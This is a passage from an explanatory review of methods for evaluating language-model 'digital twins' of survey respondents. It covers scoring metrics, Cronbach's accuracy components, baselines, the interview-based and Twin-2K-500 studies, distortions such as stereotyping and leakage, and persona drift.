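*Correlation across questions within one person* compares Ruth's ten ratings with her twin's ten. It rewards a twin for predicting which statements she will rate higher than others. But some statements are popular with nearly everyone, so a twin can do this well by knowing how people usually answer. In the example, the correlation is a perfect 1 for both A and B, because each person and each twin rates the first statement higher. (With only two questions it can only be 1 or −1, so a real test needs many more.)

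*Correlation across people within one question*, or individual signal, compares everyone's answers to one statement with their twins' answers. The score is higher when the twins put people in the right order, and the statement's popularity does not raise it. In the example, the twins all give the same answer to the second statement, so the correlation is undefined. Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.

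Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both correlations for several models and compared them with 1,000 rounds of random answers. The correlations within a person were consistently higher than those across people. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation than theirs, but calculated it across questions. The two figures therefore measure different abilities.

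### Ranking people without matching them

Twins can also rank people well while missing their actual answers. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4 when rating how little control they feel over their lives on a scale from 1 to 7. Twins given only demographic facts answer 3 and 3, while twins given full profiles answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, so both pairs are 83 percent accurate, but only the pair with full profiles correctly ranks the two people. In the real data behind this example, full profiles raised the correlation across people from 0.11 to 0.56 while accuracy hardly changed.

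Whether that improvement is useful depends on the task. A firm choosing which half of its customers to contact needs only the ranking. A clinic that offers help to everyone who answers 4 or more also needs the level. The twins with full profiles would lead the clinic to the right decisions here, but only because 3 and 5 fall on the correct sides of the cutoff.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* argues for relying on errors instead of correlations, because when most people's scores lie close together, a correlation can be low even though every prediction is nearly right. But a twin can then also achieve a small error by giving everyone a typical answer. The researchers therefore reported errors separately for the lowest-scoring quarter of people, the middle half and the highest-scoring quarter. GPT-4's average error in predicting openness, a personality trait, was 0.50 points on a 1–5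 scale, but about 1.1 points for the least open quarter.

### Cronbach's four components

Psychologists met the same problem in the 1950s, when they measured how well people understand one another. They asked a judge to fill in a questionnaire as another person would, as a twin has to do, and treated close agreement with that person's own answers as a sign of empathy or insight. In *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (1954), a technical report that preceded his better-known 1955 article, Cronbach showed that this score mixes several abilities.

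Cronbach split the error in each prediction into four parts. In the table, *x̄* is the average of all the people's answers, *x̄*<sub>p</sub> is one person's average over all questions, and *x̄*<sub>i</sub> is the average answer to one question. The *y* terms are the same averages for the predictions. The last column shows the results of his method for A and B, with the errors squared, summed over the two questions and averaged over the two people.

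| Component | What the predictions have to get right | Error | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | How high people's answers are overall | *ȳ* − *x̄* | 0 |
| Differential elevation | Who tends to give higher answers than others | (*ȳ*<sub>p</sub> − *ȳ*) − (*x̄*<sub>p</sub> − *x̄*) | 0.5 |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which questions get higher answers than others | (*ȳ*<sub>i</sub> − *ȳ*) − (*x̄*<sub>i</sub> − *x̄*) | 0 |
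| Differential accuracy | How a person departs from the average on a particular question, given how high that person's answers usually are | What remains | 0.5 |

The twins of A and B make no error in elevation or stereotype accuracy. Their entire error is in the two components that distinguish one person from another, and any prediction that treated A and B alike and got the averages right would have an equally large error. The error in the example with answers of 2 and 4 can be separated in the same way. Twins that answer 3 and 3 have the right average, so their error is entirely in the difference between the people. If the twins answer 3 and 5 instead, that difference is correct but the average is one point too high.

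"Stereotype" is a neutral term here for the judge's picture of people in general, which can be excellent even if the judge has no insight into individuals. Cronbach cites a finding that judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described a typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the stranger as an individual. In another study, judges estimated how many people would pass various test questions. The worst judges improved greatly once the researchers told them how difficult a few of the questions were. Their mistake had mainly been in the overall level of their estimates, which is what elevation measures. The psychologist David Kenny calls this kind of error *constant bias*, the difference between the average perception and the average truth.

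Later researchers often use a simpler division into two. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* describes *normative accuracy* as agreement with the characteristics of the average person, and *distinctive accuracy* as agreement with what is unique to the person being judged. One way to estimate both is to fit the equation

*y* = *a* + *b* × *m* + *c* × (*x* − *m*)

where *m* is the average person's answer to a question. The number *b* then reflects normative accuracy and *c* distinctive accuracy. For the twins of A and B, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.

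The theory behind that paper predicts that people who try hard to be accurate will gain distinctive accuracy and lose normative accuracy. Twins might face a similar trade-off, because a longer profile can move a prediction away from the typical answer, which is often a good guess, without moving it close enough to the person's own answer.

### How much of a difference is stable

Cronbach's components don't separate lasting differences between people from chance variation in their answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) make that separation in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, using questions that people in Twin-2K-500 answered again about four weeks later. They study how far each person's answer to a question deviates from the average answer.

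They found that 61 percent of the variance in these deviations was stable and 39 percent was noise. Only 6 of the 61 points came from some people giving higher answers overall. The other 55 were specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less. A twin that captured only Ruth's tendency to agree with statements would therefore miss most of what is stable and distinctive about her answers.

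These figures also limit how high a twin can score. Ahn and colleagues score twins by the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations, pooled over people and questions. If nothing can predict the noise, the highest possible score is 0.61, or a correlation of 0.78. A correlation of 0.4 is thus about half of what a perfect model of these people could achieve. The limit depends on the questions and the interval, so it doesn't carry over to other surveys.

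### What to compare a twin with

To see what the profiles add, Peng and colleagues compared full twins with three alternatives:

- Random answers, which show how much credit the scale gives away.
- An empty-persona baseline, in which the same model receives no information about the person. Any improvement over it comes from the profile.
- A demographics-only baseline, in which the model receives 14 facts such as age, sex, income, religion and party. Any improvement over it comes from something more individual than membership of these groups.

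An empty persona contains nothing to tell people apart, but its answers still had an average correlation of 0.08 with people's answers. In some of the studies, participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version as people's did. A small correlation can therefore reflect differences between the questions people saw.

The average answer of the other participants is a harder baseline to beat. Ahn and colleagues used this average as each person's prediction, and it was more accurate than the twins in all four datasets they examined. They also reviewed 52 studies that had applied such simulations. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. All six averaged errors or agreement, and none reported this baseline.

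The baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses human answers to the same question the twin is used to predict. It can't be computed for a question that nobody has answered yet, and there a twin might still be the best available guide. But the advantage doesn't matter here, because the comparison tests whether a high score is evidence that the twin captures anything about the individual, not which method forecasts best.

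Some baselines are too easy to beat. The main one in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* is a random score drawn for each person from the population's distribution. If scores follow a bell curve, its average error is about 41 percent larger than that of predicting the population average for everyone, so a model could beat it just by guessing near the average. The study also reports results for three harder baselines: the population average, the midpoint of the scale, and the same model without the person's writing.

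### Whether a twin fits its own human best

Researchers can also test for individual information by scoring each twin against a different person's answers. If the twins of A and B are swapped, their accuracy stays at 87.5 percent because the two twins are identical. Swapping the twins that answered 3 and 5 for people who answered 2 and 4 raises their average error from one point to two.

Ahn and colleagues reassigned twins to other participants in this way 10,000 times. The squared correlation was 4.4 percent with the correct pairings and never exceeded 0.04 percent after reassignment, so the signal, though small, did depend on matching each twin to the right person. It could still come from demographics alone, since most reassignments pair a twin with someone of a different age, income or party. Swapping twins only among people who share those characteristics would be a stricter test.

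Peng and colleagues asked instead whether a twin's answers are closer to its human's or to those of the empty persona. Their twins, built with GPT-4.1, were closer to the empty persona. Park and colleagues found that twins built with the newer Claude Opus 5.5 from both interviews and surveys were closer to the human. The test is somewhat biased against twins, because a person's answers vary randomly from day to day, so even a perfect twin would not match them exactly, while a model's answers to the same prompt usually vary much less.

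### Comparing the spread of answers

The last common comparison is the *spread ratio*, the standard deviation of the twins' answers to a question divided by that of the people's answers. A ratio below 1 means the twins differ from one another less than the people do. Peng and colleagues treat a ratio near 1 as a sign that the twins are free of language models' tendency to produce similar answers for different people.

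Cronbach's mathematics suggests caution about that goal. If the predictions have the right average, the mean squared error on a question is

σ<sub>y</sub>² + σ<sub>x</sub>² − 2*r*σ<sub>y</sub>σ<sub>x</sub>

where σ<sub>y</sub> is the spread of the predictions, σ<sub>x</sub> the spread of the people's answers and *r* the correlation between them. The error is smallest when σ<sub>y</sub> equals *r*σ<sub>x</sub>. With a correlation of 0.4, the best spread is only 40 percent of the human one. Setting σ<sub>x</sub> to 1, the error is then 0.84. Predicting the average for everyone gives 1, and matching the full human spread gives 1.2. Twins that look as varied as real people can therefore be less accurate than a single answer repeated for all of them.

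Cronbach argued that a teacher with poor information about individual pupils should teach them all in the way that suits a typical pupil, because adapting on weak evidence can do harm.

The right spread depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the best guess about Ruth should accept predictions that stay near the average when there is little evidence about her, but estimating how many people hold extreme views requires the full human spread. A realistic spread is not evidence that the predictions capture what distinguishes one person from another. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the twins' typical spread from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but Ahn and colleagues found that the predictions then captured less than half as much of people's question-specific differences as before.

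## Predicting survey answers that people have already given

A common way to test a twin is to hide some of the answers a person has already given and ask the twin to predict them. Researchers need to collect each person's data only once and can then test any number of models on the same hidden answers. The best-known study of this kind is by Park and colleagues, who have published several versions since 2024, using two generations of language models.

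### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

Park and colleagues recruited American adults in the summer of 2024, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked scripted questions aloud and followed up on the replies. The script came from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, so the researchers could not tailor it to their tests. It began with the participant's life story and went on to family, work, politics, health, religion and money. Participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words.

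Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a 44-question personality inventory, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. About 1,450 people finished the first round, and 1,052 finished both.

In the 2024 version of the study, each twin was a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o containing the person's transcript and notes on it that the model had written from the viewpoint of experts such as psychologists and economists. The twins matched 68.85 percent of people's answers to the General Social Survey, while people matched 81.25 percent of their own answers two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of 85 percent. *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), a news article from Stanford's institute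 for human-centered AI (HAI), publicized this number, and many people have quoted it since.

The 85 percent includes answers that a twin could get right by luck. Random guessing would have matched 27.03 percent of the answers. Subtracting that from both figures leaves 41.82 out of a possible 54.22 points, or about 77 percent. This adjusted score still includes answers that a twin could get right by knowing how most people answer. The survey also repeated questions from the interview, such as whether the person was married, and a twin could look up those answers in the transcript.

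### What the 2026 version found

For the November 2026 version, Park and colleagues removed the survey questions that the interview had in effect already covered. GPT-4.1 compared all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions, and people checked the results. Park and colleagues dropped 27 survey questions, on subjects such as marital status, political party and parents' education, which left 150. They also built new twins with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, using five kinds of information. The table shows the share of answers that each kind of twin matched.

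| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, party and ideology | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| A short self-description by the person | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

The demographic twins did hardly better than always choosing the most common answer, which would have matched 59.3 percent. People matched 79.5 percent of their own answers two weeks later. Twins built from interviews closed half of the gap between those two figures, and twins built from both interviews and surveys closed two thirds. The normalized accuracy of these combined twins was 92 percent.

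Switching from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 improved every kind of twin by roughly four points, including the demographic ones. Adding an interview raised scores by about the same amount with both models, 9.4 points with GPT-4o and 9.0 with Opus 5.5. This suggests that Opus 5.5 is better at predicting how people answer in general but not much better at using what a particular person says.

The interview twins still matched 67.1 percent of answers after the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript. They matched 68.7 percent when a bullet-point summary replaced the transcript, so they were relying mainly on the facts and opinions in the interview and very little on how the person spoke. Interviews helped most with questions about background, work, religion and well-being, while survey answers helped most with attitudes, which probably explains why the two work better together.

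There is also good evidence that the combined twins used information about the individual. When a person's combined twin and demographic twin gave different answers, the combined twin matched the person's own answer 64 percent of the time, and the demographic twin only about a quarter of the time.

### Learning from other people's answers

Park and colleagues achieved the highest accuracy in the study by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They trained it on the interviews, surveys and answers of four fifths of the participants, tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated the groups until every participant had been in the test group. With an interview and survey answers in the prompt, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 69.0 to 75.2 percent. A version trained and tested with demographic facts alone reached only 62.2 percent, so most of the benefit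 depended on having detailed information about each person.

Fine-tuning makes the task easier because the model learns how hundreds of other people answered the question it has to predict. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a conventional statistical method, can also learn from those answers. They learn rules of the form "people who gave these answers to other questions tend to give this answer here." With about 840 people's answers to each target question, they were right 72.6 percent of the time, about as often as the combined twins. With 200 people's answers, they were right 69.8 percent of the time, about as often as the interview twins.

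A firm that already has survey data on its customers could therefore put a new question to a few hundred of them and predict the others' answers without a language model. Twins have a clearer advantage when nobody has answered the question yet. They also work directly from interviews. When the researchers converted the interview transcripts into numbers for the conventional method, its accuracy was 61.6 percent, no better than with demographic facts.

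### Choices with money at stake

The results for the economic games were very different. In one game, the participant received $5 and decided how much to give to a stranger. In another, the participant could send some of $3 to a partner, who received triple the amount sent and decided how much to return. In a third, four people could contribute to a common pool, which the researchers doubled and split equally. Participants also played the partner's role in the second game, and a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

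On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for demographic twins, 0.28 for interview twins and 0.29 for combined twins. None of them did reliably better than predicting that everyone would make the average choice in each game, which gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21. The fine-tuned model reduced the error to 0.24 by giving almost everyone the same answer.

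Stanford HAI described the 2024 twins' performance on these games as a "66% correlation," which is a normalized figure. The raw correlation for GPT-4o was 0.51. The researchers calculated it across each person's five choices, so it largely reflects which games usually draw larger amounts. Within a single game, the correlation across people averaged 0.11 for Opus 5.5 interview twins and 0.04 for demographic twins, compared with 0.44 for people's own repeated choices.

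One reason for the failure is that the interviews contained little relevant information. When Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants, it found a basis for inferring their choices in only 5.5 percent of cases. Park and colleagues also suggest that people's descriptions of their values may not reveal how they act when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding records of observed behavior or asking participants how they would divide money with others.

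### Eight distortions

Twins can predict individuals' answers fairly accurately and still misrepresent the group. Park and colleagues collected eight such distortions from earlier research and measured how much interviews and surveys reduced them.

| Distortion | Measure | People | Demographic twins | Combined twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages | Gap between the twins' and people's average answers, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
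| Too little variety | Spread of answers relative to people's | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Wrong distribution | Average number of answer options by which responses would have to move to match people's distribution | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Answers too closely linked | Average strength of the correlation between two questions | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Collapse onto one dimension | Share of all variation that a single underlying dimension can explain | 14% | 43% | 24% |
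| Ideological sorting | Average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Exaggerated experimental effects | Size of effects relative to people's | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Hyper-rationality | Excess movement toward the choice that earns the most money | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.043 |

The combined twins closed a median of 53.5 percent of the gap between the demographic twins and people, and the fine-tuned model closed 69 percent. Only hyper-rationality did not improve.

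The fourth, fifth and sixth distortions are closely related. A demographic twin of a conservative tends to give the conservative answer to question after question, but real conservatives hold a mix of views. A party strategist who relied on such twins would overestimate how much a voter's opinion on one issue reveals about the others. The combined twins have this problem less because they are based on more information than an ideological label, but their answers are still much more closely linked than people's.

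"Hyper-rationality" is a doubtful name for how the combined twins played the games. The measure counts only differences toward higher earnings, and most of the excess came from the common pool, to which people contributed 74 percent of their money and combined twins 56 percent. In the game with a partner, people sent 68 percent and combined twins 52 percent. Partners returned enough that sending everything would have earned the most, so the twins were less rational than people in that game.

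The model's default behavior explains the pattern better. Without any information about a person, Opus 5.5 sent half, contributed half and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Interviews and surveys changed this behavior only in the prisoner's dilemma, where the combined twins cooperated 70 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people.

The exaggeration of experimental effects causes the clearest practical problem, because researchers often use an expected effect to decide how many people to recruit. In one of the five experiments, participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medications, either deliberately or by accident. Those told it was deliberate were more likely to choose a task that involved assigning blame. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations among people, 0.81 among combined twins and 2.52 among demographic twins. In another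 experiment, on stepping into a conflict between friends, the effect was 0.90 among people and 5.18 among combined twins. For the four experiments that had a clear effect on people, a researcher relying on the interview twins' results would have planned for 3 to 20 participants per group, when 21 to 145 were necessary.

The twins did get the direction of all four effects right. The fifth experiment had no significant effect on people or on the interview and combined twins, but it did on the demographic twins. Five experiments are too few to show how often this would happen. Park and colleagues had committed in advance to comparing interviews, self-descriptions and demographics, but they added the combined twins, the fine-tuned model and the distortion measures later. Five of the researchers now have stakes in companies that simulate people with AI.

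### Twins from survey answers alone

Surveys cost less than two-hour interviews, and many organizations already have survey data. The Twin-2K-500 dataset covers 2,058 Americans. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, each person answered 279 questions on personality, 85 on cognitive ability, 34 on economic preferences and 14 on demographics. The survey also included 48 questions from classic experiments in behavioral economics and 40 on whether the person would buy a product at a given price.

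Those last two groups make up the 88 answers that Toubia and colleagues hid. Their twins therefore had to use personality, abilities and preferences to predict choices of a different kind. Accuracy was about 72 percent, or 88 percent of people's own consistency. This result is not directly comparable with the 72.8 percent for Park's combined twins, because the questions differed and Toubia's scoring gave partial credit for near misses on numerical answers.

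Kinzinger and Hartmann asked whether twins need specially collected data. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed German residents since 1984 about their work, income, homes, families and health. The panel resembles the data that firms build up over years from customer databases and repeated surveys. They drew a random sample of 500 people from the 2023 wave and took 949 answers from each. Every twin received 38 basic facts. They split the other questions at random, making 728 available for the profile and keeping 183 for testing.

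They then compared 60 ways of building a twin. These combined three models small enough to run on a single graphics processor (Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3), five amounts of information, two ways of presenting it, and answering with or without written reasoning first. The license for the data ruled out the leading commercial models. The main results were:

- The best accuracy was 78.8 percent, from Gemma 4 with all the information and written reasoning. With the 38 basic facts alone, the same setup reached 74.8 percent.
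- More information improved the ranking of people much more than it improved accuracy. From the basic facts to the full profile, the correlation across people rose by an average of 0.22, while accuracy rose by about five points. The highest correlation was 0.59, from Qwen 3.
- Most of the benefit came from the first three quarters of the profile questions. Adding the last quarter helped little and sometimes made the ranking worse.
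- With the full profile, the original questions and answers gave higher accuracy than a written summary of the person.
- Choosing the questions on which people differed most worked no better than choosing questions at random.

One version of Qwen 3 was about 65 percent accurate with no information about the person and 76 percent accurate with a full profile. Ordinary panel data can therefore supply a profile that improves predictions.

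But most of the hidden questions were about people's circumstances. More than a fifth were about migration and integration, many others were about housing, jobs or income, and only about 4 percent were about attitudes, values or personality. Circumstances constrain one another more tightly than opinions do. For example, a retired woman who owns her home will probably report no commute and no rent. The high correlation may result as much from these constraints as from any insight into character, so a firm that wants to predict tastes cannot assume it will get the same result.

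### Personality from social-media posts

Many people have never taken part in a panel or a long interview but have written a great deal online. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* tested whether such writing is enough to predict their personality scores. It used 125 Facebook users who had each written at least 25 posts and taken a personality test. The average user's posts totaled fewer than 900 words. GPT-4 and three much smaller models read each user's posts and answered a 60-question personality inventory as that user. The researchers then compared the resulting scores on five traits with the user's real scores.

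The posts helped in some cases and made no difference in others. They cut GPT-4's average error for openness from 0.58 to 0.50 points on a five-point scale, and for agreeableness from 0.69 to 0.60. But Gemma, one of the small models, had an error for openness of 0.47 without the posts and 0.49 with them.

The twins tended to give scores near the average, and their errors were usually larger for people with unusually low or high scores. Sometimes the errors were large at only one end of the scale. GPT-4 was off by about 1.1 points for the least open quarter of users but by only about 0.2 for the most open quarter. Most users in this sample scored high on openness, so a model that described nearly everyone as open would produce this pattern and would be wrong about the people a personality test is supposed to pick out.

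The researchers then gave each model the person's real trait scores instead of the posts, to find out whether the models had trouble reading personality from posts or trouble answering in character. GPT-4 answered convincingly for extraversion and neuroticism, even for people at the extremes, and less consistently for the other traits. The small models still often drifted toward average answers, so they evidently had trouble acting on a description of someone's personality even when it was correct.

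These results come from old models working from short texts, and Park's data show how much both conditions matter. With two-hour interviews, GPT-4o's average error on the same five traits was 0.67 points, slightly worse than the 0.65 from predicting the sample average for everyone. Park and colleagues gave the same interviews to Opus 5.5, and its error was 0.57, falling to 0.47 when it also had survey answers. People's own scores changed by 0.30 points in two weeks.

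Even the newer twins predict differences between people less well than differences between one person's traits. The Opus 5.5 interview twins' scores correlated with the real ones at 0.83 across a single person's five traits (0.86 with survey answers added), but at only 0.56 across people on the same trait. By comparison, people's own scores two weeks apart correlated at 0.86 across people.

### When the input contains the answer

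A hidden answer is a fair test only if the twin's other data doesn't contain it. For example, including the 27 questions that Park and colleagues removed raised the share of answers that the Opus 5.5 interview twins matched from 69.4 to 72.4 percent, a difference about as large as the benefit of combining interviews with surveys.

Removing duplicate questions doesn't remove every answer from the transcripts, because people volunteer information. The researchers had Opus 5.5 check the transcripts of 200 participants against the 150 remaining questions. The average person had stated the answer to about 10 percent of the questions, and had stated or implied the answer to 41 percent. One participant said, "I've been on disability for about 17 years," which almost certainly means that person has no supervisor at work. Participants had stated or implied 70 percent of the answers about facts of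 their lives, compared with 26 percent of those about their political attitudes. On questions whose answers participants had neither stated nor implied, the interview twins were still about 5 points more accurate than the demographic twins.

Whether this overlap is a flaw depends on what the test is for. A company filling gaps in its customer records benefits from a model that can find facts scattered through a long conversation. But finding a fact the person has already mentioned is a different ability from working out what they would say about something new, and a single accuracy figure combines the two.

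Twins built from surveys face the same problem. For the General Social Survey, the researchers removed only the questions the twin was answering, so the twin still had the person's answers to related ones. In the 200 cases they checked, those other answers stated or implied 55 percent of the hidden ones. Kinzinger and Hartmann removed near-duplicate questions from the German panel but split the rest at random, so closely related questions could fall on both sides.

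A twin's accuracy can also be inflated when its information and the answers it predicts were collected around the same time. A person who fills in a survey on a bad day may give gloomier answers throughout, and a twin given half of those answers can predict the gloom in the other half. Park's retest allows an estimate of this effect. When the researchers scored the combined twins against people's answers from two weeks later, accuracy fell from 72.8 to 70.7 percent. The survey twins lost 1.6 points and the interview twins 0.9, while the demographic twins, whose information does not depend on mood, lost only 0.1. The later scores are fairer to compare with people's own 79.5 percent, because that figure also compares answers given two weeks apart.

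Tests with hidden answers can therefore show that a person's data contain information about their other answers and that a model can extract it. They are weaker evidence that a model can predict answers to unfamiliar questions, because the hidden and visible answers usually come from the same questionnaire, and often from the same day. Peng and colleagues gave digital twins a harder test in 19 new studies.

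## Predicting answers to new questions and in new situations

Suppose Ruth's profile contains her answers to 500 survey questions. What a researcher asks her twin next can differ from those questions in several ways:

- The *question* may be new, such as whether employers should let software screen job applicants.
- The *materials* may be new. Ruth may have said how she chooses between products, but not which of two particular printers she would buy.
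- The *situation or incentive* may change, as when her employer enrolls her in a pension plan unless she opts out.
- The question may come late in a *long conversation*, when the profile is only a small part of the text the model is working from.
- *Time* may have passed, and her life may have changed.

A twin that predicts Ruth's answers to new questions well may still fail after a long conversation or a change in her life. The most thorough evidence is about new questions and new materials.

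### Nineteen new studies of the same people

Between April and June 2025, Peng and colleagues invited the people whom the Twin-2K-500 twins model to join 19 new studies. In all, 1,784 people took part, each completing more than seven studies on average. The topics included privacy, hiring, luxury goods, political donations and creativity. Some studies repeated published designs, while others used unpublished or new ones. The researchers preregistered the studies and 164 outcomes, publicly committing to them before collecting the data. They did not predict how well the twins would do, and their later analysis of the twins' errors was exploratory.

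The twins, built with GPT-4.1, received the same surveys as their humans, including the same version of any question that varied between participants.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Individual signal |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| None (empty persona) | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.001 |

The full profile raised accuracy by only 1.4 points over the same model with no information about the person. Its 0.2-point advantage over demographics alone was not statistically significant. The full profile helped more with ranking people. The individual signal was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the profiles contained usable information about individuals. But the average correlation of 0.197 is weak. The twins' answers account for only about 4 percent of the differences between people (0.197 squared).

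Nobody knows how much of the other 96 percent a perfect twin could have predicted, because people's own answers to the new questions vary from day to day. In one of the studies, participants repeated a questionnaire on minimalism, a taste for owning few things, after about four and a half months. Their two scores correlated at 0.75, which gives a partial idea of the limit on prediction. A score from a whole questionnaire is usually more stable than a single answer, so the limit is probably lower for many of the outcomes.

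The twins were not very accurate about groups either. Their average answer to a question typically differed from the people's average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten people would estimate the average about as well. A firm that can reach a few dozen customers would therefore usually learn more by asking them than by using twins.

The individual signal was higher for questions about cognitive skills, people's dealings with technology, and social matters such as conflict and personality. It was lower for political questions, for positive or negative judgments, and for questions with a socially desirable answer. These patterns are tentative because the analysis used 19 characteristics of the outcomes to explain results from only 19 studies.

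### How the twins' answers were distorted

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The first is *insufficient individuation*, meaning that the twins differed too little from one another and from the underlying model. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. In one study, almost all of the twins gave high school graduation as their father's highest level of education, while the real fathers' education varied.

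The second is *stereotyping*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed from their humans' answers by 0.25 on average, but from demographics-only twins' answers by only 0.13. Some of that closeness is expected because the same model produced both sets of answers. A study of pricing rules gives more direct evidence. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to favor regulating fees, and the twins exaggerated liberals' support. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar result from separate analyses of Twin-2K-500, in which a few facts from the profile predicted the twins' answers better than they predicted the people's.

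Third, the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance, a pattern Peng and colleagues call *representation bias*. They suspect that more of the model's training text comes from such people. For moderates, a simpler explanation may be that they choose the middle of the scale more often, which limits how far off a prediction can be.

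The twins also had *ideological biases*. Compared with the people they modeled, they expressed more trust, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less concern about targeted advertising. In a study of creativity, people rated ideas lower when told that an AI had produced them, whereas twins rated them lower when told that a human had. A company that used these twins to test an AI product would probably get overly favorable results.

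The last distortion is *hyper-rationality*. The twins showed far more knowledge of hidden fees and recommendation algorithms than the people they modeled, and they more often chose the answer that experts consider correct. With newly written descriptions of printers, televisions and phone plans, people showed the attraction effect but the twins did not. In this effect, adding a clearly inferior version of one product makes people more likely to choose the better version.

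### When the model already knows the experiment

Six hundred people took part in two experiments on default effects, people's tendency to stay with the option that applies if they do nothing. One used the exact wording of a famous 2003 experiment on organ donation. Participants read either that they were donors unless they opted out, or that they were not donors unless they signed up. In the other, the default was either a green electricity supplier or a cheaper one.

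The twins got both results wrong. People were more likely to choose green electricity when it was the default, but the twins showed no significant effect. The default made no significant difference to people's decisions about organ donation, but it had a large effect on the twins' decisions. When donation was the default, 88 percent of twins remained donors, compared with 61 percent of people.

Peng and colleagues attribute this to *leakage*, in which a model reproduces a result because the study was in its training text. Leakage usually makes a model look more accurate than it is, but here it would have made the twins less accurate, because the participants did not behave like those in the original experiment.

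The explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers created the electricity experiment, which they call novel, by changing the companies' names in a published design. They therefore compared a very famous experiment with a less famous one.

Another study by Peng and colleagues also suggests leakage. Earlier research had found that asking people to think about accuracy made them less willing to share false news relative to true news. Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,003 people and a different set of headlines, all chosen to be entertaining. Asking about accuracy had no reliable effect on people, but it had a strong effect on the twins, in the direction the earlier research had found. Because the headlines were different, if leakage was responsible, the model must have recognized the design of the experiment. Changing the materials may therefore not be enough to prevent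 leakage.

The default experiments also show that a group result can reveal little about individual predictions. The twins correctly predicted 69 percent of people's choices about electricity, even though they missed the group effect there, but only 58 percent of people's choices about organ donation.

Twins don't always reproduce the results of well-known experiments, however. Zhang and Ma tested twins on 16 classic effects that the Twin-2K-500 participants had shown. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. In one task, people estimate the number of countries in Africa after seeing an arbitrary number, which tends to pull their estimates toward it. Twins built with Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95 percent of cases. Here too the training text made the prediction wrong, this time by supplying a fact that most of the participants didn't know.

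### Acting on stated beliefs

To predict what Ruth would do in a changed situation, a twin has to apply her attitudes as well as state them. *Belief-behavior consistency* is the degree to which a simulated person acts as its stated beliefs imply. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) examined it in simulations of trust. The researchers asked language models how the people they were about to play would behave, then ran the simulation and compared the models' actions with their answers. The two differed systematically, both for individual characters and for whole populations. A model could fail to apply a plausible belief it had stated, or one the researchers had given it. Because the study compared a model's statements with its own behavior, it doesn't show which, if either, would match a real person.

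Simulations shouldn't be perfectly consistent, because people don't always act on their beliefs either. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li et al., 2026) therefore compares simulations with 15 published studies of people's attitudes and behavior around online security and privacy. In one of those studies, giving people control over which of their answers would be published led them to disclose more sensitive information. The benchmark also tests relationships between attitudes and behavior, such as whether people with stronger security attitudes also intend to take more precautions. Across 12 models, average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models were not reliably better.

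Some setups scored above 95 on behavior tests, but a high score means the simulated effect was very strong and in the right direction, not that it closely matched the human effect, which may have been modest. Under the scoring formula, a simulation in which the experiment has no effect scores 50, and a score of 95 requires a behavior to be about 63 times as common in one condition as in the other. The simulated people were also invented from demographic facts, and the benchmark compares them only with group results.

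In the minimalism study by Peng and colleagues, 200 people completed the questionnaire and then chose between sparse and crowded versions of an apartment, a wardrobe, a bedroom and a home office. The link between people's scores and their choices ranged from 0.44 to 0.56, where 1 is a perfect relationship, compared with 0.57 to 0.65 for the twins. A direct test found no statistically significant difference in how strongly scores predicted choices, so this is only a hint that twins may follow their stated traits too closely. A twin that did so would be wrong about someone who claims to love simplicity but lives in a cluttered home.

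### Drift in long conversations

A twin may start in character but gradually diverge from its assigned role, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) calls persona drift. One proposed cause is that the instructions become a smaller part of the text as a conversation grows, so they have less influence on what the model writes. Another is that training rewards models for agreeable and socially desirable responses, which can make a difficult character more polite.

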